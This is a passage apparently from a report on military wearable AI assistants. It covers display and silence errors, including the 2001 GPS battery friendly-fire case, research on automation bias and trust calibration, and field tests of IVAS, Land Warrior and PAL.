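Ordinary software can catch some of these errors by listing any number, time or place that appears in only the scout's report or only the summary. It can also check whether the summary has dropped words such as "not", "without" and "unconfirmed". It will miss errors introduced by paraphrasing and will sometimes raise false alarms. The simplest solution is to show the scout's own words whenever a report affects the next decision. The scout's message is only eight words long and does not need a summary.

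### Wrong display: the accident of December 2001

The clearest case of a handheld device misleading its user happened on 5 December 2001 near Shawali Kowt, a village north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. US Special Forces were there with the fighters of Hamid Karzai, who became the country's interim leader later that day. An Air Force controller on the ground was giving aircraft the position of a Taliban outpost.

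*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) gives an unnamed senior defence official's account of what happened. The controller used a handheld Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver to calculate the outpost's latitude and longitude in minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. Minutes later, the crew of a B-52 bomber needed the position in decimal degrees. The controller did a second calculation and recorded the result, and then the receiver's battery died.

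When the controller replaced the battery, the receiver came back on showing its own position, as its makers had programmed it to. The controller didn't realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber. A 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb then landed on the command post that the Americans and Karzai's men were using.

The bomb killed three American soldiers. Two died immediately and the third during evacuation, according to Rhem (2001) in *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*, an official Pentagon news report from the same day. Rhem reports 19 injured, while Loeb reports 20. Flying glass cut Karzai's face and head.

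The number of Afghans killed is much less certain. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, a summary of that day's official briefing, gives five. PBS Frontline's *friendly fire* gives at least 23. Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives about 25, which matches what Karzai's brother and one of his bodyguards told the paper. The higher figures are more convincing because a Central Command spokesman told the newspaper that the military did not have good numbers and that he had no reason to challenge the brother's account.

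The cause is well reported, but these accounts cite no published official finding. The Los Angeles Times also attributes the accident to the battery change, again citing unnamed defence officials. ARSOF History's *Weapon of Choice*, an official history of Army special operations, gives the same explanation but bases it on "initial indications". Lawrence Journal-World's *Death of U.S. soldier in Operation Anaconda investigated as friendly fire* reported on 29 March 2002 that the case was still under review. The three matching explanations may all come from the same investigation, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

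If the explanation is right, the receiver correctly measured and displayed its own position, and the error arose because replacing the battery had changed which position the displayed coordinates referred to. The controller had recorded the right coordinates before the battery died, so comparing them with the screen would have exposed the difference.

The two formats would have made it harder to compare the coordinates with the jet's. For example, a latitude of 31°30′36″ is the same as 31.51°, but few people could see that at a glance during a battle. Someone who misread 31°30′36″ as 31.3036° would be wrong by about 23 km, an error that another person would probably notice. The receiver's own position was a much more plausible wrong value because it was in the same area as the outpost.

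The official who spoke to Loeb called it "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and saw a serious training problem. Soldiers should know how their equipment restarts, but training still relies on every user remembering a hidden rule under that stress, and a designer can remove the rule.

#### Silent defaults

A silent default is a value that software fills in without telling the user. To avoid one after a restart, the field for a distant position should be empty until the user enters or restores a position. The wearer's own position needs its own label and place on the screen. Before sending a position that is meant to be distant, the device can compare it with the wearer's and ask the user to confirm it if the two nearly match.

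A wearable assistant can lose many more values than the receiver could. Suppose the patrol leader changes the battery at 02:30. The software might reload the original mission table and bring back a destination that the commander has since changed. It might stamp every stored report with the restart time, so that the 18:00 sighting of the bridge looks new. If it has lost its list of the observations it has already counted, it will count the drone report again when the next copy arrives. It might also treat a bridge with no report as standing.

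The device should save these entries in storage that keeps its contents when the battery dies. When it restarts, it should first show a short summary of what it has recovered and lost: "Restarted 02:31. Mission table 5 restored. Bridge report lost: condition unknown." The leader can read this in a few seconds and then request the missing report from the second-in-command's device.

A frozen screen is a simpler display error with a similar effect, since the wearer takes an old picture for a current one. A clock with moving seconds shows that the screen is still working, provided the same program draws the clock and the map. Otherwise the clock may keep running above a map that stopped ten minutes ago.

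### Silence when a warning was due

On 1 March 2026, soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait took shelter in bunkers at 07:00. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that a loudspeaker announced "all clear" at around 09:38, and the soldiers took off their helmets and other protective gear. About 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone hit the command post and killed six of them. According to the Army's report, radar had not detected the drone and no alarm sounded.

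CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that US and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes. A system can therefore have a good overall record and still miss the attack that hits a particular building. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers, but survivors say that commanders ignored warnings about the port's weak defences. The Army has blacked out much of the nearly 400-page report.

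An "all clear" based on sensors means only that they detected nothing, so its value depends on how likely they were to detect a problem if there was one. The patrol's bridge starts with a 10 per cent chance of being down. If the drone photographs it and the classifier, working as well as it did in tests, labels it "standing", the chance falls to 1.2 per cent. If the drone never takes off, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The device gives no warning in either case, so the leader can't tell the two apart unless the screen also shows when the bridge was last checked.

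A device can fail to give a warning for many reasons. The glasses may have switched off their camera to save power, or a security tool may have isolated the application that carries reports. A rule against repeating alerts may hold back a reminder that the leader needed just before the turn-off. The software may also have crashed.

A regular signal can expose some of these failures. If the device should give a short pulse at each planned landmark, and the patrol passes the stone water tank without one, the leader knows something is wrong. A separate timer can also vibrate when the main program has not responded for a minute. Neither check would reveal a sensor that has stopped detecting anything while the program still runs, so each sensor needs its own test.

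Before departure, the patrol can send a report, marked as a test, that the bridge is down and see whether the warning reaches the leader's wrist. This tests the whole path from the radio to the wearer in about a minute. The device must then record that the test report was withdrawn, or it may repeat the false warning to the patrol at 02:35.

| Kind of error | How it arises | What the wearer may notice | Check |
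|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Wrong place, old report, false signal or planted message | Conflict with the map, the step count or another soldier's device | Compare independent sources; keep the sender and time |
| Wrong recognition | The scene differs from the training pictures | Labels that change, or contradict what is in plain view | Try the classifier on nearby objects whose state is known |
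| Wrong reasoning | A bad rule, a copied report, or an invented or omitted fact | Forecasts that keep slipping; details missing from the original report | Recalculate with ordinary software; show the original words |
| Wrong display | A silent default, confusing formats or a frozen screen | A value that changes after a restart, or stops changing | Leave lost values blank; label what each number refers to |
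| Silence | A blind sensor, a lost feed, a suppressed alert or a crash | Often nothing, or a missing routine signal | Show the last check; send a test report through the whole system |

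## Over-trust and under-trust when time is short

A patrol that tests its device before leaving will still get some wrong advice. The harm this does depends on the leader, who at 02:35 has five minutes to accept or overrule the message on the screen.

The leader can go wrong in three ways. The first is to follow wrong advice, such as advice to take the ford when the bridge is standing. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The second, an error of omission, is to assume that nothing is wrong because the device is silent. For example, the leader might hear the river running much louder than expected and dismiss it because the device gave no warning. Both errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or rely on its silence instead of checking other evidence. The third is to ignore good advice, such as a correct warning that the bridge is down, which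 researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion.

Correcting over-trust can cause under-trust, since a leader who learns to doubt every message will also doubt the correct ones. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the device as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. The right amount of trust can differ between two entries on the same screen. Just after the patrol passes a landmark, the leader has good reason to trust its position on the map, but much less reason to trust a classifier's assessment of a bridge from images taken in rain.

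Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. People used a decision aid in a simulated process-control task until they were used to it working perfectly. The aid then failed for the first time, giving either a wrong answer or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. This is only partly reassuring about missing advice, because people diagnosing a fault know there is one to find, while a patrol leader whose device gives no advice doesn't know whether there is anything to look for.

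### Why people trust too much or too little

The best-known explanation of over-trust is divided attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. When a device has worked well for an hour, its user has a reason to attend to something else. The user then checks the evidence behind the advice less often, and may not take it in even when looking at it. In some experiments, both experts and beginners opened information that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

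Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had earlier described automation bias as a mental shortcut, in which people use the aid's answer instead of making the effort to search for information. The two accounts overlap but suggest different remedies. If attention is the problem, the patrol leader needs fewer things to do at once, but if people are saving effort, making them answerable for the result should help. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation bias errors.

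People also defer to a machine because it seems competent. A fluent voice may therefore win trust that the device has not earned.

Under-trust often begins with a visible mistake. In 2002 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain. The students said they expected more of an automated aid than of a human one, but they were more likely to disregard the automated aid when they should have used it. Dzindolet attributed this to people expecting machines to be nearly perfect, so that a machine's error counts against it more than a person's would. People also usually can't see the reasons for a machine's judgement, as they can for their own.

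#### When heavy reliance is sensible

Some researchers think it is unfair to call people complacent when they are using their time well. Neville Moray argued in 2003 that someone who misses a fault while monitoring a system should be called complacent only if they were checking it less often than would have been best. If a device is nearly always right and checking takes effort, the best policy is to check rarely, even though this means sometimes missing a fault.

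In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Participants relied less on the AI's wrong answers when checking became easier or a correct answer was worth more. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, at least roughly, rather than accepting answers without thinking.

Suppose a device gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90. A soldier who always follows the advice makes 10 errors. One who accepts all the good advice and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes makes only two. But people who check advice also reject some that is right. If the second soldier also rejects 10 per cent of the good advice, that adds nine errors, for a total of 11, which is one more than the soldier who never checks.

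| How the soldier uses the device | Wrong advice followed | Good advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks everything and never rejects good advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Checks everything and rejects 10 per cent of good advice | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Checks only the 20 least certain cases, equally imperfectly | 4.4 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the soldier checks only the 20 cases in which the device is least certain, which are assumed to contain seven of the ten mistakes. The soldier catches 5.6 of those seven, misses the three mistakes among the other 80 cases, and wrongly rejects 1.3 of the 13 good pieces of advice among the 20. At a minute per check, this takes 20 minutes instead of 100.

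Checking every piece of advice breaks even when the soldier wrongly rejects eight of the 90 good pieces, or about 9 per cent. For a device that is right in 98 cases out of 100, the break-even rate falls to about 1.6 per cent. So as a device improves, its user must be much better at telling good advice from bad for checking to be worthwhile. This is a strong argument for relying heavily on the device, as long as it is still right 98 per cent of the time during the mission. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a commander may accept ten needless detours to avoid one failed delivery.

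### Following wrong advice in simulated missions

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested how the form of advice affects decisions. Eighteen people matched friendly units with targets in a simulated command task. The software either only organised the information or recommended a decision, and it was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Correct help made decisions faster. At 80 per cent, the software's mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended decisions than when it only organised information. At 60 per cent, its mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of help.

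This fits the attention account. A recommendation lets the user skip the evidence, and the user has more reason to skip it when the aid is more reliable. This is another reason to show the evidence behind advice such as "take the ford". The experiment had only 18 people, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to random advice. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of them. A humanoid robot, which described itself as able to process images but fallible, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated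 missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

The participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They weren't changing their answers blindly, however. If they had done so regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent:

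0.417 × 72.1 + 0.583 × 27.9 = 46.3

So people kept some ability to tell when they had been wrong, but the robot's opinion outweighed much of it. Those who changed their minds had been less confident beforehand than those who did not (49 compared with 66 on a 100-point scale), and they were no more confident afterwards. A soldier who follows a device's advice may therefore still doubt it, and a commander should not take compliance as evidence that the soldier has checked the advice.

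The robot's agreement also had an effect, raising people's confidence by 16 points even though it contained no information. On patrol, a device that happens to agree with the leader's mistaken belief would make it harder to correct.

These participants may not have been to blame for trusting the robot too much. They were unsure, they had reason to think the robot could help, and nothing in the task could show them that it was guessing. The experiment is better evidence about design, because users who never see how a device's past advice turned out can judge it only by its manner. People who rated the robot as more intelligent followed it more often. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots slightly more than the least humanlike. A designer who wants users' trust to match the device's reliability has little reason to give it a face or a personality.

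### Experience, and how far volunteers can stand in for soldiers

Much of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a much broader sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a suggestion from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

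People with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's suggestions. This rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much and more knowledge corrects this. The pattern is plausible, but the fall is less certain than the rise because few people had the most background in AI. The figures also count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people.

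Participants' confidence in their own skill also affected how much they relied on the AI. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong later changed their answers after more than a quarter of its suggestions, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on a task like this. Their later study with Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found a difference. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

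| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed an answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed an answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

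About half of the AI's advice was wrong, and the cadets followed the wrong advice roughly 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public. This large difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. They suggest that military education may explain it. That is possible, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots were widespread, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

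The figures for rejecting good advice seem to include rounds in which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. The scoring would count these as rejections. The evidence is that the total of 516 cadet rounds almost equals the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were such rounds. By that rough estimate, they accepted about half of the AI's real corrections. The near-identical percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to AI advice.

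Kahn and colleagues also see good calibration in the cadets' response to descriptions of the adviser's testing. That response would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting a label. A supplier who calls a device "extensively tested" could get the same response, whether or not the tests included conditions like a wet night by a river.

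*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command post with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. Each cadet then faced an invented dilemma about how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the person changed their answer. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 ended up with their original answer.

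The dilemma has no agreed answer, so this result measures the advice's influence rather than the cadets' errors. The groups were also so small that the true rates for robot and human advice could differ by about 25 percentage points. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, people who move one way and then back are probably responding to whichever consideration they heard last. When a choice involves competing aims, such as arriving on time and staying out of the village, the device should show both at once.

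Volunteers are a reasonable guide to the kinds of mistake soldiers will make, because everyone has limited attention and wants to save effort. It is hard to predict from volunteers how often soldiers will make these mistakes. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the volunteers did, which suggests that volunteers may overstate the problem. But a tired patrol leader looking after seven people has less attention to spare than a cadet answering a 12-minute survey.

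### What less time does

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds differed from the easier ones in both time and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came second, so the result doesn't show whether being in a hurry makes people rely more on a machine.

Tobias Rieger and Manzey tested time pressure in two experiments, first published in 2020. People searched X-ray pictures of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some alone and some with an aid. When the aid gave its advice before they looked, having less time made people less accurate, with or without the aid. When it gave its advice after they had looked, time pressure worsened performance only for those working alone. Neither experiment showed that people used the aid better under time pressure. People with the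 aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they were still overruling good advice when time was short.

In 2024 Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used the help and which kinds were most useful. The effect depended heavily on the person, because those who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't.

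Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Each X-ray stayed on the screen for a fixed time, so screeners gained little by accepting the advice early. Accepting the AI's answer to a logic puzzle saves the time needed to solve it. A glance at an X-ray also gives the user some evidence at once, while a half-solved puzzle may give none. Hurry should therefore increase reliance most when accepting the advice saves time and the user has no quick way to check it.

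Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to decide and still gave way to the robot more often than not, so being unsure was enough to make them defer. The patrol leader at 02:28 is in a similar position, with 12 minutes to spare but no view of the bridge. Extra time would help only if the leader could use it to get a second sighting. When a hazard is in plain view, such as a gap in the path, the leader should use the available seconds to look at the ground, and a device that makes the leader read first would waste them.

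### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

Two military disasters appear often in arguments about trust in machines. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter.

Kahn and colleagues present this as under-trust. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In *Wired for War* (2009), Peter Singer argued instead that the crew had trusted the computer over the hard data.

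The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not fit either version well. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and linked it to a military code. The crew had to work out from the measurements what the aircraft was, so it is too strong to say that Aegis "correctly identified" it. The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, and also recommended changes to how the displays showed altitude. The case is better evidence about how people read a display under stress than about how much they trust automation in general.

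The Patriot cases look more like over-trust. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that normally left the system on its automatic settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, put much of the blame on uncritical trust in automation and the training that had encouraged it.

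Britain's Ministry of Defence gave a longer list of causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classed the jet as a missile aimed at the battery, and the Tornado's own identification equipment was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Automation bias helps to explain why they accepted the label, but not why the label was wrong or why they had so little other information, so an investigation that blamed only the crew's trust in the system would have left most of these faults in place.

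### Remedies for misplaced trust

#### Showing confidence

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) tested a friend-or-foe aid for soldiers. Such an aid sends a signal to a transponder, and a reply reliably means "friend". No reply means only "unknown", which could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In a simulation with 24 people, those who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately than those who did not. People's reliance on the aid was related to how much they said they trusted it, but not clearly to how reliable they believed it was, though 24 people are too few to settle that point.

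A soldier can't tell from a single overall reliability figure which message to doubt. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 flying instructors use an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The half who saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence had fewer ice-related stalls than the others and were more likely to reverse a first response that proved wrong. This result is among the most relevant to the patrol because the pilots were skilled, busy and short of time.

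An assistant can also express doubt in words. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search tool. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the tool less often and got more questions right.

A confidence display takes up space and takes a moment to read. The larger risk is that the confidence figure is wrong, for example because the drone's classifier performs worse at night than it did in tests. A leader who trusts the figure will then rely on the classifier too much.

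#### Giving reasons

Giving users reasons can increase their trust without improving their judgement. In three further studies with pictures of camouflaged soldiers, published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who had seen the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when this was unwarranted. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect with modern AI in 2021, when explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

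Language models add a further problem because they can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

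Reasons help when they make advice easy to check, as in Vasconcelos's maze experiments. A patrol leader has no way to check "River conditions suggest structural failure", but if the assistant says "One drone picture, 02:20, brown water over the deck", the leader can open the picture or ask the operator about it.

#### Making the user decide first

A device can hold back its advice until the user has made a judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited most. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments also support giving advice after the user's own judgement, at least for reducing the harm from time pressure.

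Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, and still changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. Deciding first makes people form a view, but it doesn't give them the evidence or confidence to defend it.

The method also requires that the user have something to judge. Asking the patrol leader to guess the state of an unseen bridge would waste time and might fix a bad guess in the leader's mind. The method is better suited to checking position. At a track junction, the leader can point to the patrol's position on the map and then look at the device, which takes a few seconds and gives two nearly independent estimates. If a hazard is urgent, the device should warn the leader at once.

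#### Training on the device's failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to use a fault-finding aid in a simulated process plant. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, though they still did not check everything they should have. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded from the wider literature that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the problem without removing it. The West Point results are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effect of training from that of other differences between cadets and other people.

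This training can also produce under-trust. The students in Dzindolet's study saw an aid make mistakes and then doubted it even when it was reliable. A trainer should therefore show soldiers the conditions in which the device fails, along with plenty of cases in which it is right. For the patrol's classifier, the trainer could use 50 pictures of bridges by day and 50 on wet nights, giving the correct answer after each. The soldiers would learn to calibrate their trust by doubting the classifier more on wet nights.

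#### Practice without the device

People also monitor an automated task better after doing it themselves for a while. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, participants watched an automated engine monitor while flying and managing fuel. After 40 minutes, they were missing most of its failures. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes, and when the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model of learning that reproduces this benefit.

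On a training march, the leader could navigate one leg in four by map and compass, which would also slow the loss of basic skills. This takes longer and leads to more navigation errors, so it should be done in training or on an easy stretch of a real march, rather than in the half-hour before a decision point.

The leader also needs to find out afterwards which answers were right. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI that made one systematic error. When the researchers took the AI away, people kept making the same error and extended it to ambiguous images. A soldier who has absorbed the device's mistakes can practise without it for a long time and only reinforce them. On the training march, someone who knows the ground should therefore compare the leader's and the device's answers at each junction with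 the true position, and go through the differences with the leader afterwards.

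## Testing the device before soldiers depend on it

On a training march, someone who knows the ground can count how often the device is right. An army that plans to buy thousands of devices also has to find out whether patrols do better with them than without. A device could be right nine times out of ten and still leave a patrol worse off if the leader looks at the device on their wrist instead of the path, or stops listening to the river.

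### A test, step by step

Testers should first write down a claim that the results could contradict. "Improves situational awareness" is too vague. For the patrol to the aid post, the claim could be that when the bridge is down and the network fails, patrols with the device deliver the supplies before 05:00 more often than patrols without it, and enter the village no more often. The buyer should choose these measures before the exercise starts, because after a long exercise testers can always find something that improved. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) recommended this for one measure, asking the IVAS programme to define, before its next test with soldiers, the level of user acceptance it needed.

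The test should compare a unit's performance with the device to the same unit's performance with a map, a radio and its current equipment. Patrols without the device should hear the drone's report over the radio, since otherwise the test would measure the value of the drone rather than the device. Each patrol walks two similar routes, one with the device and one without, and half of the patrols use the device first. Soldiers improve with practice, so if every patrol used the device second, that improvement would be mistaken for an effect of the device.

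If 80 per cent of patrols deliver on time with current equipment and 90 per cent do so with the device, testers need about 200 marches with each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few armies will organise 400 night marches. Testers can manage with fewer if each patrol marches both with and without the device, and if they record how many minutes early or late each delivery was, which gives more information than recording only whether it was on time.

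The test marches should be about as hard as real ones. Testers should cut the network without warning, sometimes before the drone's report arrives and sometimes after, and take away the other patrols' radios at the same moments. The second night of an exercise is a good time for this, because the soldiers are tired from carrying full loads for a day. On perhaps one march in five, testers should plant an error, such as a report about the wrong bridge or no report of a collapsed one. More frequent errors would teach soldiers to doubt everything, and the test would then overstate how carefully they check. An umpire who knows the true situation should walk with each patrol and stop it before anyone gets hurt.

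| What the device does | What the testers record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct warning | Whether the leader acts on it, and how quickly | Leaders ignore it, or act only after passing the turn-off |
| Gives a wrong warning | Whether the leader checks it first | Most patrols make the needless detour |
| Stays silent about a planted problem | Whether anyone notices the problem some other way | Patrols without the device notice it more often |
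| Stays silent because nothing is wrong | How often the leader looks at the screen | The screen takes more attention than a paper map does |

Whoever judges the deliveries should work from a log of times and positions that doesn't reveal which patrols had the device.

### Why a demonstration or a survey is not enough

In a demonstration, the vendor usually chooses the problem and prepares the data. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced plans in under a minute, with a viability rating of 97 per cent. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. The trial was better than most demonstrations because it compared the software with people, but the vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets, put the data into a standard form and translated the written material for the software. A patrol's device would have to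 work from unprepared input, such as a half-heard radio message with a wrong grid reference. A fairer trial would have given the human planners the cleaned data too, or counted the vendor's preparation time.

Soldiers answering a survey can judge a device's weight and comfort well, but they can't easily judge whether it improved their decisions, because nobody tells them about the warnings it failed to give. In late 2019, conventional soldiers and marines tried an early IVAS prototype and, according to DOT&E, responded favourably to how useful it seemed. Dislike is probably more informative than approval, because soldiers who dislike a device may leave it in a bag, where it can't advise them.

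### What past tests found

#### IVAS

The Army's test of a later version, IVAS 1.0, in May and June 2022 had several features of a good test. An infantry company at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also used both the headset and their current equipment on three live-fire ranges, by day and by night.

DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company did better on its missions with its current equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea, eyestrain or neck strain, and they preferred their existing night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior. Task & Purpose quotes the test office as calling these symptoms "mission-affecting physical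 impairments".

Three missions are very few, since the single mission with current equipment would come out best one time in three even if the equipment made no difference. The overall verdict is still convincing because the shooting results, the symptoms and the soldiers' preferences all supported it. In its entry for the following year, DOT&E said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the headset did not represent the one the Army would put into production. The earlier result still holds, but only for the headset that soldiers wore.

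The later fixes were never tested as hard. Microsoft changed the software to make versions 1.0 and 1.1 more reliable, and changed 1.1's hardware to improve the view in low light. It tested these changes itself, and DOT&E staff watched some of the tests. For version 1.2, the developers narrowed the field of view from 70 to 60 degrees to reduce distortion and eye fatigue, but Defence Industry Europe reports that the results were only slightly better than with 1.0. The programme office tried 1.2 with soldiers in 2024, including two infantry squads that August. DOT&E noted that the office's events were not meant to reproduce operational conditions, and recommended a realistic and stressful assessment. DOT&E reported that the Army scheduled one for April 2025, then cancelled it along with all further testing and production of IVAS.

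When a supplier or an army says it has fixed a fault, the fix still needs to be tested. After the 2019 trial, the Army told Janes that it had dealt with most of the faults or would do so before fielding. Defense Daily reported that, before the 2022 test, DOT&E complained that the programme still had no adequate plan for measuring whether the new version had improved on the old one's faults. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded in its 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* that version 1.2 had not adequately solved the problems with low light and helmet weight. By then the Army had almost 10,000 headsets of versions 1.0 and 1.1 that it will not field.

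#### Land Warrior

In 2006 the 4th Battalion of the 9th Infantry Regiment tried the Army's Land Warrior system for several months at Fort Lewis, Washington. The journalist Noah Shachtman reported that many of the soldiers found it heavy and not worth carrying. Early in 2007 the Army moved to end the programme, but the battalion still took the system to Iraq that year for its first use in combat. By then the soldiers had stripped it down, and mainly leaders wore it.

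The soldiers used the system to see where everyone was and to mark places on a shared map, such as houses they had already searched. Their opinion of it improved, and the Army decided to buy more sets for another brigade. This is encouraging for learning from field use, but there was no matched battalion without the system, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the equipment. The battalion could also charge batteries in its armoured vehicles, and the system showed positions but gave no advice.

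#### PAL

DARPA's PAL (Personalized Assistant that Learns) was closer to an adviser, although its users sat in a command post. In *The Impact of Automated Cognitive Assistants on Situational Awareness*, Fischer tested it with 12 officers in two teams, each acting as a brigade staff. Each team did one trial with the Army's usual command-post software and one with PAL added.

| Measure | With PAL | Without PAL |
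|---|---|---|
| Officers' own rating of their awareness (lower is better) | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Average score on quizzes about the situation | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| Time to submit a piece of work | 9 min 13 s | 10 min |
| Quality of the work (higher is better) | 2.89 | 2.53 |

Every measure favoured PAL, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The ratings came closest, with a gap that would arise about six times in 100 if PAL made no difference. Practice seems to have mattered at least as much as PAL. Across both systems, the officers' rating of decision support improved by 0.32 points from the first trial to the second, while the overall gap between the systems was 0.21 points. The quiz scores are the most promising result because they measure what the officers knew rather than what they thought of the software. They are a good reason to run a larger test, but they don't help much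 in predicting how a patrol leader would perform in the field.

#### SBMC

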